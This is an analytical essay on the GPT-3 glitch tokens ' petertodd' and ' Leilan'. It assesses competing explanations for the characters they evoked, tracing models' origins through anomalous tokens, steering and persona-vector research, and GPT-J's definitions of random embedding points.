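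In text-davinci-003, ' petertodd' and ' Leilan' were much less opposed and were often allies. The model replaced ' petertodd' with ' Leilan' so often that some of its stories about the pair had two characters named ' Leilan'.

Watkins also ran into this problem in a simulated interview. When he asked davinci-instruct-beta "Who is Leilan", it responded with an interview in which the character's creator answered the question. He continued the interview by asking the creator whether Leilan and petertodd were the same character. Of the seven replies he posted, five amounted to no and two to yes. All seven used "Leilan" for both names. Four of the five denials distinguished a kind goddess called Leilan from a fiercer figure also called Leilan.

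In *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, Rumbelow and Watkins took such replies as a hint that the token had two "basins", a motherly protector and a dragon-like warrior, and that the model fell into one or the other. This is possible, but the replies are weak evidence for it, because the question asked for the difference between two characters who, as far as the replies show, had the same name, and "one is gentler" is an obvious answer. The table offers slightly better support, since 15% of davinci's completions mentioned war and 32% mentioned motherhood.

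### Civilisation and technology

Watkins also asked text-davinci-003 what would happen if Leilan steered human civilisation, and summed up the completions as utopian, with a lot of "flowery magic". The same question about ' petertodd' had mostly produced completions about AI and bad outcomes.

He then asked what kind of technology the model would associate with ' Leilan'. Of 250 text-davinci-003 completions, 62% mentioned AI and 28% robotics. The AI figure is as high as any he had reported for ' petertodd', but it can't be interpreted because Watkins reported no control name for this question, though he had reported one for the ' petertodd' questions about AI. The question itself brings up technology, and AI is an easy answer for an AI model to give about an unfamiliar name. In davinci-instruct-beta, only eight of 250 completions (3.2%) mentioned AI or robotics.

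### Where the goddess could have come from

A mythological theme alone doesn't show that the models had learned anything about ' Leilan', because the words Roberts collected from text-davinci-003 for the variable name 'attRot' have one too. GPT-J shows a more specific sign. According to another comment, its nearest token to ' Leilan' is ' Metatron', another character from Puzzle & Dragons, once the glitch tokens that are close to everything are removed.

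The game's dragon goddess has wings and flaming swords and fights monsters alongside other deities, which accounts for the dragon, fire and war in the outputs. The game explains little else about the character, because it has almost no story and the pages about her that Watkins found were mostly statistics and strategy advice. A reader who knew the game added that players called her Suzaku in its early days, after the red bird on which she is modelled. If so, some of the text about her would not contain the name Leilan.

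Watkins pointed to fan fiction to explain Leilan's part in the struggle against darkness. He found two stories from 2015, by different writers, in which she fights Satan together with Metatron, Tsukuyomi and others from the game. If a large share of the few texts containing ' Leilan' were stories like these, training could have tied the name to a war between good and evil. Nobody has shown that either story was in GPT-3's training data, and two stories are not much text. The neighbour in GPT-J doesn't settle whether fan fiction was the source, since the game's own lists would also put the two names close together.

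Tell Leilan, an archaeological site in Syria, is the best explanation for the references to Mesopotamia. The name always follows a space in running text, so each mention would normally contain the token ' Leilan'. Rumbelow and Watkins reasoned that people in the ancient city must have worshipped Ishtar for centuries, and that GPT-3's training data included archaeological texts in which the two names appeared near each other. The counts only partly support this inference. If the link came from the same archaeological writing, davinci and davinci-instruct-beta should have shown it more than 6% and 1% of the time, respectively. The later model text-davinci-003 may have been trained on more text about the site, or its extra training may only have strengthened a weak association.

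*Exploring the petertodd / Leilan duality in GPT-2 and GPT-J*, which returned to the question after OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-3, adds some support. It collected 250 completions per prompt at temperature 1 from two sizes of GPT-2 and from GPT-J, including completions of "The archetype ' Leilan' represents". Three chatbots then summarised the completions, and their summaries mention Sumerians, Akkadians and the beginnings of farming, which fit an archaeological excavation much better than a fire dragon. The experiment is weaker evidence for the goddess, because the prompt again contains "archetype" and nobody counted the themes. For the smallest model, one chatbot reported a mother, wife and healer, while another put rulers, kings and priests first.

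Watkins also suggested Leilani, a turtle in the video game *Animal Crossing*, as a source, because sea turtles kept appearing in completions for both ' Leilan' and ' petertodd'. The tokenizer makes this less likely, because it applies merges in the order it learned them. ' Leilan' is among the last, so in "Leilani" the common ending "ani" should form first, and the word would never contain the token ' Leilan'. But GPT-3 had learned something about how its tokens are spelled, so the similarity between the names could still have influenced it. A search prompted by another completion also turned up players and characters with similar names in the *Final Fantasy* games, but Watkins gave them little weight.

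Motherhood is the second most common theme in the outputs of two of the three models. Ishtar, a goddess of love, sex and war, was not chiefly a mother, and the game's Leilan isn't one either. The word "archetype" in the prompt probably accounts for much of the theme, since the Great Mother is among the best known of Jung's archetypes.

None of the proposed sources explains why the outputs link Leilan to the Moon. Ishtar, whom Rumbelow and Watkins called a lunar goddess, was associated with the planet Venus. The Mesopotamian moon deity was the god Sin, often named as her father. In Puzzle & Dragons, Leilan's element is fire. The closest candidate is Tsukuyomi, the moon god who appears beside her in the game and the fan fiction, and whose name text-davinci-003 also substituted for ' petertodd'. A model with only a few dozen examples to learn from might well confuse the two. The name's resemblance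 to Leila, from the Arabic word for "night", is another possible explanation. Neither has been tested.

Another possibility is that the model had learned only that Leilan was a female deity and filled in the rest from the most familiar kind. Before the February change, ChatGPT did something similar when given the Japanese token for Zeus, also from Puzzle & Dragons. It confused Zeus with Poseidon, Hera and the sun goddess Amaterasu, so it had apparently learned that the name belonged to a god, but not which one. With ' Leilan', the same partial knowledge would produce a goddess nearly every time, and poems about her would include the moon.

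## 2023: how the characters changed from model to model

Watkins's prompts about ' Leilan' produced a goddess in all three of the GPT-3 models he compared, but the ' petertodd' character varied. It tended to be a villain in davinci and davinci-instruct-beta, and a hero or sage in text-davinci-003.

Such differences help test the two explanations, which lead to different predictions about them. If ' petertodd' stands for an archetype that models learn from human storytelling as a whole, any capable model trained on enough text should have that archetype, whatever the details of its training, though the string attached to it might vary. One commenter on Watkins's post predicted that with another vocabulary, some other string would produce very similar outputs, because a good model of human language needs a concept of the enemy whom people avoid naming.

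If the character is left over from training, it depends on the few texts that contained the token and on the random starting values of the token's embedding. Models built from the same base model should then produce similar characters, while models from separate training runs should often produce different ones. Training a model to follow requests could change the character's tone under either explanation, so it matters which base model each of Watkins's models came from.

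### Satan and Melchizedek

Watkins gave text-davinci-003 the same character questions that had produced the answers Satan and the Tower from davinci-instruct-beta. *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon* reports text-davinci-003's main answer for seven of the twelve sources.

| Source | davinci-instruct-beta | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| The Bible | Satan | Melchizedek, a priest-king in Genesis |
| Harry Potter | Voldemort | Severus Snape |
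| Shakespeare | Iago | Prospero, the magician in *The Tempest* |
| Star Wars | Darth Sidious | C-3PO, a robot |
| Star Trek | Q | Data, an android |
| The Simpsons | Mr Burns | Comic Book Guy |
| Tarot cards | The Tower | The Hermit |

Watkins mentioned "some overlaps" in the other sources, so these are probably the rows where the models differed most. Snape and Data had each come third among davinci-instruct-beta's answers, so part of the change was a reordering of answers the older model already gave.

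GPT-4 commented that the characters on the list share knowledge, wisdom and isolation. A chatbot given seven names will usually find something they have in common, and wisdom doesn't fit Comic Book Guy. The two robots do fit the links to AI that Watkins had found in the same model. Melchizedek, who appears in Genesis without parents or history, would also suit a name that the model couldn't place. As with the older model, the write-up gives no answers for a made-up name to compare these with.

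Watkins also replaced Leilan with ' petertodd' in the prompt "Leilan is the archetype of" and compared the models at temperature 0. The two older models described an anti-hero and text-davinci-003 described a hero. He thought the reversal "couldn't be more blatant" and attributed it to reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's completions, a second model learns from the comparisons to predict people's preferences, and the developer adjusts the language model to score well on those predictions. Watkins reasoned that this training left ' Leilan' alone because a goddess of love and nurture is already friendly and polite, but that it had to remove the "bad guy", at least "in some (very loose) sense". He cited as support the stories that pair the two names, in which text-davinci-003 often made them allies.

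The evidence for a reversal is weaker than his wording suggests. An anti-hero is a protagonist who lacks the usual virtues, and so is much closer to a hero than Satan is. The comparison rests on completions at temperature 0, where glitch tokens often gave different results between attempts. The base model had also produced a heroic ' petertodd' at temperature 0, in the tale where he saves the world. And text-davinci-003 wrote positively about nearly everything, so it might have written "hero" after any unfamiliar name.

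Still, the tone did change, and human feedback is a plausible cause. But attributing the reversal to feedback would require knowing that text-davinci-003 started out as the same model as davinci.

### Tracing a model's base with ' SolidGoldMagikarp'

Glitch tokens had provided evidence on this point two months before Watkins's write-up. A 2 February 2023 post in the Twitter thread *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023) described a way to match instruction-tuned models with their base models. When asked to repeat ' SolidGoldMagikarp', the base model code-davinci-002 often wrote "distribute" or "disperse". ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 reliably wrote "distribute", and text-davinci-002 reliably wrote "disperse". Instruction-tuned models from the older GPT-3 series behaved quite differently.

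The pseudonymous researcher janus and John David Pressman described the method in *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* (2023). janus first looked for a token that an instruction-tuned model strongly favoured when asked to repeat ' SolidGoldMagikarp'. janus then looked up the probability that each of five base models, including the smaller GPT-3 models ada, babbage and curie, gave that token after the same prompt. If one base model gave it an unusually high probability, janus took that model to be the instruction-tuned model's parent.

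| Instruction-tuned model | Favoured token | Its probability | Highest among the base models | Runner-up | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-ada-001 | 'Re' | 24.4% | ada, 0.30% | davinci, 0.20% | 1.5 |
| text-babbage-001 | 'An' | 65.2% | babbage, 0.46% | code-davinci-002, 0.19% | 2.5 |
| text-curie-001 | 'Go' | 11.9% | curie, 2.79% | code-davinci-002, 0.007% | 390 |
| text-davinci-001 | 'inc' | 67.2% | babbage, 0.016% | code-davinci-002, 0.007% | 2.5 |
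| davinci-instruct-beta | 'e' | 22.8% | babbage, 0.07% | davinci, 0.06% | 1.3 |
| text-davinci-002 | 'dis' | 99.99% | code-davinci-002, 32.0% | davinci, 0.04% | 860 |
| text-davinci-003 | 'dist' | 99.8% | code-davinci-002, 32.7% | ada, 0.06% | 580 |

The ratio is the highest base-model probability divided by the next highest. janus counted five of the seven rows as matches and left text-davinci-001 and davinci-instruct-beta without a parent. By the ratios, only three matches are convincing. The evidence that babbage is the parent of text-babbage-001 is no stronger than the evidence that it is the parent of text-davinci-001, a much larger model that can't have come from babbage.

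The weakness is partly due to the prompts. For the strong matches, janus added the beginning of an answer, such as "The word is" and an opening quotation mark, so the next token had to be an attempt at the string. For text-ada-001, text-babbage-001 and davinci-instruct-beta, the prompt was only the request, so the next token could be the start of any reply. The missing match for davinci-instruct-beta is therefore little evidence of where that model came from.

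janus guessed that the base model has this effect because an untrained token's embedding happens to start out close to some unrelated concept, such as distributing. Instruction tuning would hardly change the embedding, so every model built on the same base would inherit the association. The results fit this guess but don't prove it, because base models differ in their training text as well as their starting values. janus reported similar results for other glitch tokens but published figures only for this one. A commenter warned that the method needed testing on models of known origin to see how often it goes wrong.

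Pressman suspected that training runs on the same data can end up handling unfamiliar input in different ways, some of them dangerous. He hoped that odd inputs would reveal a dangerous one early enough to stop the run. Another commenter objected that the ' SolidGoldMagikarp' test may detect only differences in starting values that are unrelated to how a model reasons.

### Checking against OpenAI's own account

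janus noted that code-davinci-002 was already known to be the base of text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, so those two rows test the method more than they reveal anything. The public source was OpenAI's model index for researchers. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, drew a family tree from it:

- OpenAI made text-davinci-001 from davinci by fine-tuning it on examples written by people and on model outputs that people had rated 7 out of 7.
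- It made text-davinci-002 from code-davinci-002 in the same way.
- It presented text-davinci-003 as an improved text-davinci-002, trained with reinforcement learning on human comparisons.

*Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) takes the same training methods from the index. The family tree is consistent with janus's two strongest matches, but the test did not detect that davinci was the parent of text-davinci-001.

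The relationship between code-davinci-002 and davinci is less clear. Ye and colleagues connected the two series with a dashed line because OpenAI had not explained how their training differed. According to AIwire's *OpenAI’s New GPT-3.5 Chatbot Can Rhyme like Snoop Dogg* (2022), OpenAI described the newer series as trained on a mix of text and code from before the last quarter of 2021. The tokens 'dis' and 'dist' each had a probability of about a third in code-davinci-002 and under 0.04% in davinci. If janus's guess about starting values is right, this gap suggests that the two models came from separate training runs.

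The two models Watkins compared, davinci and text-davinci-003, therefore differ in at least three ways: the base model, the fine-tuning on highly rated examples, and the reinforcement learning. His comparison can't show that human feedback turned the anti-hero into a hero, since code-davinci-002 might have had a heroic ' petertodd' from the start. Watkins mentioned that code-davinci-002 had its own flavour of ' petertodd' outputs, but he didn't report asking it the same questions. Comparing code-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 would have shown the effect of all the further training, while comparing davinci with text-davinci-001 would have kept the older base model fixed.

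Even text-davinci-003 may not have been trained from text-davinci-002. text-davinci-002 gave 'dist' a probability of about four in a billion, while text-davinci-003 chose it almost every time. If OpenAI had continued training text-davinci-002 to make text-davinci-003, that training would have had to reverse a near-certain answer about a string that people rarely ask about. It seems more likely that text-davinci-003 started from code-davinci-002 or a close relative, which could still give either answer.

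The split between "disperse" and "distribute" also suggests how feedback training could change a character without teaching the model anything new about it. The base model was almost evenly divided between the two words, and further training made each descendant nearly certain of one. Similarly, if a base model sometimes wrote a heroic ' petertodd' and sometimes a sinister one, further training could make one of them dominant, and would favor the hero if people preferred pleasant completions. This is a milder version of Watkins's claim, and it would explain why heroes already appeared in the older models. It remains a guess, because nobody measured how often code-davinci-002 wrote each kind of ' petertodd'.

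ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 probably agreed on a meaning for ' SolidGoldMagikarp' because they shared a base, not because they arrived at it independently. OpenAI fine-tuned ChatGPT from a GPT-3.5 model. The goddess in ' Leilan' outputs carried over from davinci to the newer series, which is unlikely to be an accident of starting values. An archetype, text common to both training sets, or the wording of the prompts could explain it.

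### GPT-2 and GPT-J

GPT-2, GPT-J and GPT-3 all encode ' petertodd' as the same single token. In GPT-2 it led to Bitcoin chat and spam, and there is no record of a villain. Watkins found the tokens nearest to ' petertodd' in GPT-J's embeddings "pretty innocuous", and he said in a comment that GPT-J didn't seem to have GPT-3's associations with the name.

This is roughly what one would expect if the characters were residue of the training text. GPT-2 learned from pages linked on Reddit, where the Bitcoin developer's username could easily occur, and GPT-J learned from a different collection. An archetype present in all human writing should have left some sign in both models. Defenders of the archetype explanation can answer that the models were too small, since the largest GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-J about 6 billion, against 175 billion in davinci. The models differ in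 both size and training text, so comparing them can't show which one mattered.

The GPT-J evidence is also indirect. An embedding is only the model's starting point for a token, and the later layers can bring out associations that don't appear in a list of nearest neighbours. A fairer test would have been to ask GPT-J the character questions a few hundred times, with a made-up name for comparison.

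GPT-2 is hard to reconcile with the view that the petertodd character is purely a residue of training data. If the hostility came from bitter arguments about Bitcoin, one might expect it in the model that retained the most about Bitcoin. Perhaps GPT-2's training data included the username often enough for the model to associate it with the developer, while GPT-3 had only a faint trace of him and filled the gap with whatever the prompt and the name suggested. That would fit the variety of davinci's outputs, but it doesn't explain why they were so often sinister.

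The models differ less on ' Leilan', since GPT-2 and GPT-J also show traces of the game or the Syrian excavation. Text about either could have appeared in any large collection of web pages, so this continuity fits a residue account as well as it fits an archetype account.

### ChatGPT on 14 February

ChatGPT changed most abruptly, switching from mystical verse about ' petertodd' to cheerful praise of the Bitcoin developer. On 14 February 2023 Rumbelow and Watkins added a note to their first post saying that OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT, but that the davinci-instruct model still behaved strangely in the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models.

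"Patched" suggests a repair in response to the posts, which were nine days old. Watkins still used the word in April, but he thought the most likely mechanism was that ' petertodd' was now split into ' pet', 'erto' and 'dd'. Blocking only the ' petertodd' token in the old vocabulary would probably have produced ' pet' and 'ertodd', because 'ertodd' is also a glitch token there. A split into 'erto' and 'dd' implies a different list of merges, and so a new vocabulary.

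A new vocabulary requires new embeddings and a great deal of training, so OpenAI must have begun that work before anyone outside the company had heard of ' SolidGoldMagikarp'. The timing of the change was most likely a coincidence. Commenters on Watkins's post added that the new vocabulary had glitch tokens of its own, which would be strange if it had been meant to fix the problem.

The new vocabulary also makes it harder to trace which model ChatGPT came from. Ye and colleagues describe gpt-3.5-turbo, the chat model that OpenAI sold to developers at a tenth of text-davinci-003's price, as based on text-davinci-003, but they suspect that it was smaller. A smaller model with a different vocabulary can't be text-davinci-003 with more training, so "based on" must mean something looser.

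The villain disappeared in ChatGPT, which split "petertodd" into ordinary tokens. The different tokenization may not explain the change, because the model was also different. The "petertogg" controls in text-davinci-003 are a cleaner test of where the character came from, because they kept the model the same.

If the residue account is right, the character should disappear with the token. The archetype account is also consistent with this, if the archetype moved to another string, as the commenter predicted. Testing that would require searching the new vocabulary for a token that keeps producing a nameless enemy. In his April write-up, Watkins says only that GPT-4 uses a different token set and so has no ' petertodd' phenomenon.

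## January 2024: the archetype hypothesis and the replies to it

OpenAI withdrew all of its GPT-3 models on 4 January 2024. In the last weeks of access, Watkins reran the prompts from the original discovery, ran a larger test of which names text-davinci-003 wrote in place of ' petertodd', and had GPT-3 play ' Leilan' in hundreds of simulated interviews. He published the results soon after the shutdown, with an explanation he called "admittedly vague". He proposed that GPT-3 had learned archetypes from human writing and that the two tokens happened to point towards them.

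### The last prompts

Watkins reran the early prompts partly because at least one person online had suggested that he and Rumbelow had made up their findings. He wanted screen recordings before the models disappeared. He found that davinci-instruct-beta had changed, and the obscene insult it had always given for '?????-?????-' now came up in only about 3% of attempts.

Watkins could still get the insult by choosing among the five highest-scoring tokens at each step. The model now started with a line break, after which an opening quotation mark ranked fifth. After the quotation mark, the top choice led to an evasive reply, and "You" ranked second. From "You", the top-scoring tokens led to "You're a", where "jerk" scored higher than the obscene word. Once Watkins supplied the obscene word, the rest of the old reply followed. A fairly small change in scores can therefore make a reply that always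 appeared almost disappear. Such a change could partly explain why ' petertodd' is villainous in one model and heroic in another.

The larger test followed up on text-davinci-003's tendency to write about other names when asked about ' petertodd'. Watkins combined 96 ways of phrasing a request with 48 types of text, such as psalms, warnings and blurbs, to make 4,608 prompts. Each prompt ended partway through the assistant's reply, after words like "Sure, here is a psalm about". He recorded only the next token, so the test shows which name the model would produce but not what it would write about that name.

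OpenAI's service gave the scores of only the top five tokens, so Watkins turned those five into shares:

score(token) = exp(logit) / sum of exp(logit) over the top five tokens

| Token | Average score over 4,608 prompts | Range of its 100 highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| ' Skydragon' | 0.2215 | 0.504 to 0.615 |
| ' Leilan' | 0.2168 | 0.687 to 0.902 |
| ' Pyrrha' | 0.1096 | 0.422 to 0.675 |

Watkins compared these scores with 1,000 completions at temperature 1 and estimated that the real probabilities were about half as large, which would put ' Skydragon' and ' Leilan' at roughly 11% each. The formula also inflates scores most when the top five tokens share little of the total probability. A token with a 3% probability scores 0.30 if the top five share 10%, but a token needs 27% for the same score if they share 90%. The tiny gap between the first two averages is therefore not meaningful.

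In the 2,000 poems from the spring, ' Leilan' had come up about twice as often as ' Skydragon'. That lead disappeared once the requests were more varied, so it was probably due in part to the poem format. The model's choice depended heavily on the type of request. It typically chose ' Leilan' for a beautiful psalm and ' Skydragon' for a futuristic blurb. When the user asked for a warning to help with evil plans for world domination, it chose ' Ultron'.

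This is some of the better evidence that ' Leilan' had a religious flavour for text-davinci-003, since the model used the name for psalms although the prompt mentioned neither the name nor goddesses. The test gives less support to a sinister ' petertodd', because the names that replaced it fitted the tone of each request. The sixth most common replacement was ' sqor', a scrap of code from Kerbal Space Program that is neither a character nor a god. The ' petertodd' token seems to have pushed the model towards rare tokens in general, and the request then determined which one appeared.

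Watkins had a rough control for the substitution. When he asked text-davinci-003 for a poem about a made-up name, it wrote about that name, praising courage if the name sounded male, beauty if it sounded female and mystery if it sounded like neither. So the request alone does not make the model change the subject. Watkins did not report running the 4,608 prompts with another glitch token, which would have shown whether ' Leilan' and ' Skydragon' are specific replacements for ' petertodd' or what the model writes for any token it can't handle.

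### The ' Leilan' interviews

For the interviews, Watkins wrote a program that passed a growing transcript between two models. GPT-4 played a sympathetic podcast host, or in later runs an art therapist or a "utopiographer", and wrote the next question. A GPT-3 model wrote the reply after the label "' Leilan':". When the transcript grew too long, the program replaced part of the middle with "[corrupted text]", so GPT-3's input always included the introduction and the latest exchanges. Watkins ran the program with davinci, davinci-instruct-beta and text-davinci-003, and collected more than 6,000 pages.

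Watkins used GPT-4 as the interviewer to save labour and to avoid accusations that a human had asked leading questions. The introduction was itself leading, since the host welcomes Leilan and reads out a poem from early 2023 that had apparently been "heralding your emergence into our world". Watkins described the arrangement as GPT-3 playing a future language model that in turn plays a goddess who has emerged from inside it. He accepted that this would produce interesting text even without a glitch token. He repeated ' Leilan' throughout the text that the model was continuing to amplify something he believed he had already seen.

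GPT-4's questions also supplied much of the content. In one interview with text-davinci-003, the host asked whether mindfulness, yoga and meditation could have a place in a future society. The reply began by describing a future in which "practices like mindfulness, yoga, and meditation" were part of daily life. When the host turned to other species, the next reply described a future with a deeper understanding of them. Because these answers echo the questions, they reveal very little about the token.

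The base model's replies were stranger and depended less on the question. Many were long, hymn-like series of sentences beginning "I am", and some switched into Tibetan, Arabic or Tamil script. They often describe a mother and a moon goddess, but one reply also calls the speaker "a shapeshifter, a trickster", and another calls her a destroyer. Watkins assigns the trickster to ' petertodd'. One would expect less overlap like this if the two tokens referred to distinct figures, but the passages were selected and nobody has counted how often it occurs.

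davinci-instruct-beta wrote similar text but tended to end the session early, while text-davinci-003 kept going with calm advice about compassion and balance. That difference matches the general manner of the three models, as Watkins had seen it in other prompts.

After the shutdown he ran the same program with GPT-3.5 models, whose vocabulary has no ' Leilan' token, and reported that the character "noticeably disintegrated". This was the closest he came to a control, though it was unplanned. It suggests that the introduction alone did not produce the character. But he had changed the model as well as the tokenization, and he published no measure of how much the character had disintegrated. An interview with "Leila" or "Skydragon" in davinci, using the same introduction, would have been more informative.

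Watkins hoped that the interviews could help locate the same character inside later models, or serve as text for training them. He wondered whether such training would find a direction that the model already had or only teach it to play another part. The collection became public as the Leilan Dataset, with 600 GPT-3 transcripts. By the 2026 release he had added 1,038 responses from Anthropic's Claude models, for a total of 1,638 records. The later responses can't show what a token did in GPT-3, because they come from models that were given an existing character to voice. Claude 3 Opus in particular introduced features of its own, such as capital letters, alliteration and an enthusiasm for merging organic and artificial life.

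### Directions for archetypes

Watkins hypothesised that during training GPT-3 inferred at least two archetypes that followers of Carl Jung would recognise, "a kind of Shadow/Trickster hybrid and the Great Mother Goddess", and that its embedding space has directions corresponding to them. The Shadow is Jung's name for the side of the personality a person disowns, and the Trickster is the mischief-maker of folklore. Watkins also proposed that the embeddings of ' petertodd' and ' Leilan', which training had barely adjusted, ended up close enough to these directions that including either token in a prompt tilts the text towards the corresponding figure.

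Watkins borrowed the idea of tilting from work on steering vectors. In 2023, Alex Turner and colleagues showed that they could turn a prompt as short as one word into a direction inside GPT-2 XL. They ran the model on a word such as "wedding", recorded its internal activations at one layer, and added them to the activations for a different text. The model then brought weddings into unrelated text. Watkins thought that ' petertodd' in a folktale prompt behaved much like a steering vector for cruelty, and ' Leilan' like one for kindness.

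The rest of his case came from GPT-J, whose embeddings are public. After his work with Joseph Bloom on first letters, he had GPT-4 match tokens to the 22 picture cards of the Tarot and found it easy to train classifiers that predicted the match from the embedding alone. He concluded that some directions encode archetypes, but added that characters from Shakespeare or *The Simpsons* would probably have worked almost as well. That caveat weakens the conclusion because, if nearly any set of labels has matching directions, finding one for the Great Mother does not show that she has a special place in the model.

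Later research makes the first part of the hypothesis look more reasonable than it did in early 2024. In 2025, researchers working with Anthropic described a way to compute what they called persona vectors. They had a chat model answer the same questions under two opposite instructions, one to show a trait such as evil and one to avoid it. The vector for that trait was the difference between the model's average activations in the two cases. Adding the vector during other conversations made the model show more of the trait. So models do have internal directions that control something like character, and one of them can make a model malicious.

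Work published in January 2026 on an "assistant axis" is closer still to the ' Leilan' interviews. The researchers computed directions for 275 roles in three open models and found that the roles differed mainly in how far each was from the model's usual helpful assistant. Pushing a model far from the assistant end often made it speak in a mystical, theatrical way. They found the same axis in base models. This points to a simpler explanation for the mystical prose than the model having learned a goddess character. Anything that moves a model far from ordinary helpful text might produce it, whether a glitch token, an odd introduction or both.

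Neither result shows that the ' petertodd' embedding lay along any such direction. The researchers measured activations in the middle layers of recent models, while an embedding enters at the first layer and is then transformed by the later ones. They also chose the traits in advance and wrote prompts to elicit them, so their method would give a vector for a plumber as well as for a trickster. The second part of Watkins's hypothesis, that two particular tokens happened to align with two particular archetypes, needs separate evidence.

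He suggested that the online hostility to Todd, the game full of gods and the archaeological writing about Tell Leilan may have pushed the two embeddings towards their archetypes, which would partly explain the alignment. Others proposed the same sources as full explanations of the characters.

### Starting values or traces of training

John David Pressman, who had worked with janus on matching models to their base models, replied that glitch tokens are probably just random starting values that training never corrected, because the strings occurred only a few times or not at all. He added that anyone could make new ones by replacing a token's embedding with noise in an open model such as Llama 2 70B. He also noticed that some of the ' Leilan' text resembled what he had seen when he prompted base models about their own awareness without using a glitch token.

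Rumbelow and Watkins had suggested in February 2023 that most anomalous embeddings stay close to their starting values. On this view, a token's theme comes from where its embedding happened to start, as in janus's guess about ' SolidGoldMagikarp' and "distribute".

A random embedding is unlikely to line up closely with a particular archetype. In a space with d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 1/√d. For GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions that is 0.009, which is nearly a right angle. Even the best match among 10,000 random directions would have a cosine under 0.04, an angle of about 88 degrees. But slight tilts can carry information. In *Mapping the semantic void* (2023), Watkins reported that the direction for the letter "I" in GPT-J made an angle of 88.2 degrees with the embedding of "icon", while the directions for most other letters tilted slightly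 the other way. So an untrained token could well lean towards some meaning by chance. However, that meaning would be no more likely to be a goddess than a teapot, and chance would be a poor explanation if two models with separate starting values gave the same token the same theme.

The centroid of GPT-J's token embeddings is about 1.72 from the origin, the point where every number is zero, and some of its glitch tokens lie within about 0.063 of the centroid. Two such tokens can't be more than about 0.13 apart, whereas two random tokens are on average 1.42 apart. If each had kept its random starting values, they would be much farther apart, so something moved them together. Training may have given all the embeddings a common offset while shrinking the part specific to each unused token towards zero. These tokens would then be almost identical as inputs to GPT-J, leaving little room for individual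 characters.

GPT-3's embeddings, which OpenAI never released, may be arranged differently from GPT-J's, since the anomalous tokens in GPT2-xl lie far from that model's centroid. But GPT-J's embeddings are a reason to look for distinctive characters among tokens that received some training. ' Leilan' is a plausible case, since its neighbour ' Metatron' in GPT-J comes from the same game. ' petertodd' is more doubtful, because *Mapping the semantic void* lists it among the glitch tokens close to GPT-J's centroid, though GPT-3's references to Bitcoin suggest that the token received some training in GPT-3.

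The third explanation is that the characters are traces of the few texts in which the tokens appeared. It also came partly from Watkins. Commenting in 2023 as mwatkins, he raised it for both tokens, pointing to the fan fiction about Leilan and the abuse of Todd. It fits ' Leilan' better than ' petertodd', since nobody has found the abusive texts about Todd in GPT-3's training data.

The archetype hypothesis is hard to separate from this third explanation, because Watkins uses the same texts to explain why the tokens aligned with their archetypes. The two explanations differ on how much the model already had in place. If it had a strong representation of the Great Mother, a few sentences about a goddess in a game might be enough to attach a new name to her. If it did not, the token would be a rare word meaning roughly "some goddess", and the prompts would have supplied the rest. That second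 account also fits an ordinary word such as "Astarte", which can be explained without an archetype.

The other glitch tokens are a further difficulty for the archetype hypothesis. Rumbelow and Watkins had listed about 140 weird tokens, and if under-trained embeddings readily aligned with archetypes, some of the others should have produced characters too. Commenters hoped to find a sun god, a great serpent or a prophet among them, but they mostly produced evasions, insults and words like "distribute". ' Skydragon' is a possible exception, though it has an obvious source in the game. Watkins studied ' petertodd' and ' Leilan' far more than the rest, so he could have missed less obvious characters.

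### Definitions of arbitrary points and of nothing

Watkins also tested what a model does with an embedding that belongs to no token. The idea came from his work with Bloom on spelling. They had been moving token embeddings in GPT-J along the direction for a given letter, and Watkins checked how far a word could go before the model stopped recognising it. He used the prompt "A typical definition of ' hatred' is" and increased the size of the shift:

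- With no shift, GPT-J defined hatred as a strong feeling of dislike or hostility.
- At 20 times the basic shift, the definition had become circular, "a feeling of hatred or hatred of someone or something".
- At 40 times, it was a person who is not a member of a particular group.
- At 80 times, it was a period in which a person is in love.

Other words went through similar changes, whichever direction he moved them in. In a sequel, *Mapping the semantic void III*, he moved both tokens and random points repeatedly in random directions and tracked how their definitions changed.

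In the main experiment, he had GPT-J define 100 random points at each of 112 distances from the centroid. It defined the centroid as "a person who is not a member of a group". Around distance 1, where nearly all real tokens lie, group membership was still a dominant theme, along with power, states of being and the ability to do something. Between about 2 and 200, the model often described small round things, holes, and pieces of metal or cloth. Far beyond that, it again described people united by a common characteristic. Few of the definitions mentioned modern technology.

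Watkins called this a crude ontology arranged in layers around the centroid. He had emphasized that the tokens lie in a thin shell around the origin and in another around the centroid, but this part of the pattern also appears in random data. A commenter, leogao, sampled 10,000 points from a single 1,000-dimensional normal distribution centered away from the origin and got the same two shells, because distances from any given point tend to be similar in high dimensions. Watkins accepted this and added a note to the post.

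Another commenter, Joseph Miller, pointed to layer normalisation, a step in which the model rescales its internal vectors before using them. Rescaling removes much of the difference between a point at distance 500 and one at 5,000, which would help explain why the definitions change little at large distances. Layer normalisation does not explain why the definitions are about groups and holes.

The wording of the prompt accounts for some of that. When Watkins changed it to "According to the dictionary, ... means", the definitions close to the centroid were nearly all "to be" or "to become" and no longer mentioned people or groups. The themes further out were largely the same.

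Watkins then found what amounts to the best control in the investigation, a prompt with nothing between the quotation marks. The model receives only ordinary tokens, so any theme must come from the prompt and the training text. *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* (2024) gives the results for a range of models, including 16 open base models on which he also repeated the random-point test in some form. At temperature 0, two of the Pythia models, an open family from EleutherAI, defined the empty string as someone outside the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. The GPT-4 base model defined it as "a person who is not a member of the clergy", and GPT-J as a person who belongs to a group with a common trait.

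Watkins took this as a sign that different models share an unexpected inner organisation, and he noted that it counts against layer normalisation as the main cause. But models trained by different organisations produced the same oddly specific phrases with no unusual input, so a theme can be stable, detailed and common to several models without belonging to any token. One commenter suggested that low temperature explains much of the effect. Each word in "a person who is not a member of the Church of..." is likely given the words before it, so the model can produce a long, specific phrase that is unlikely as a whole.

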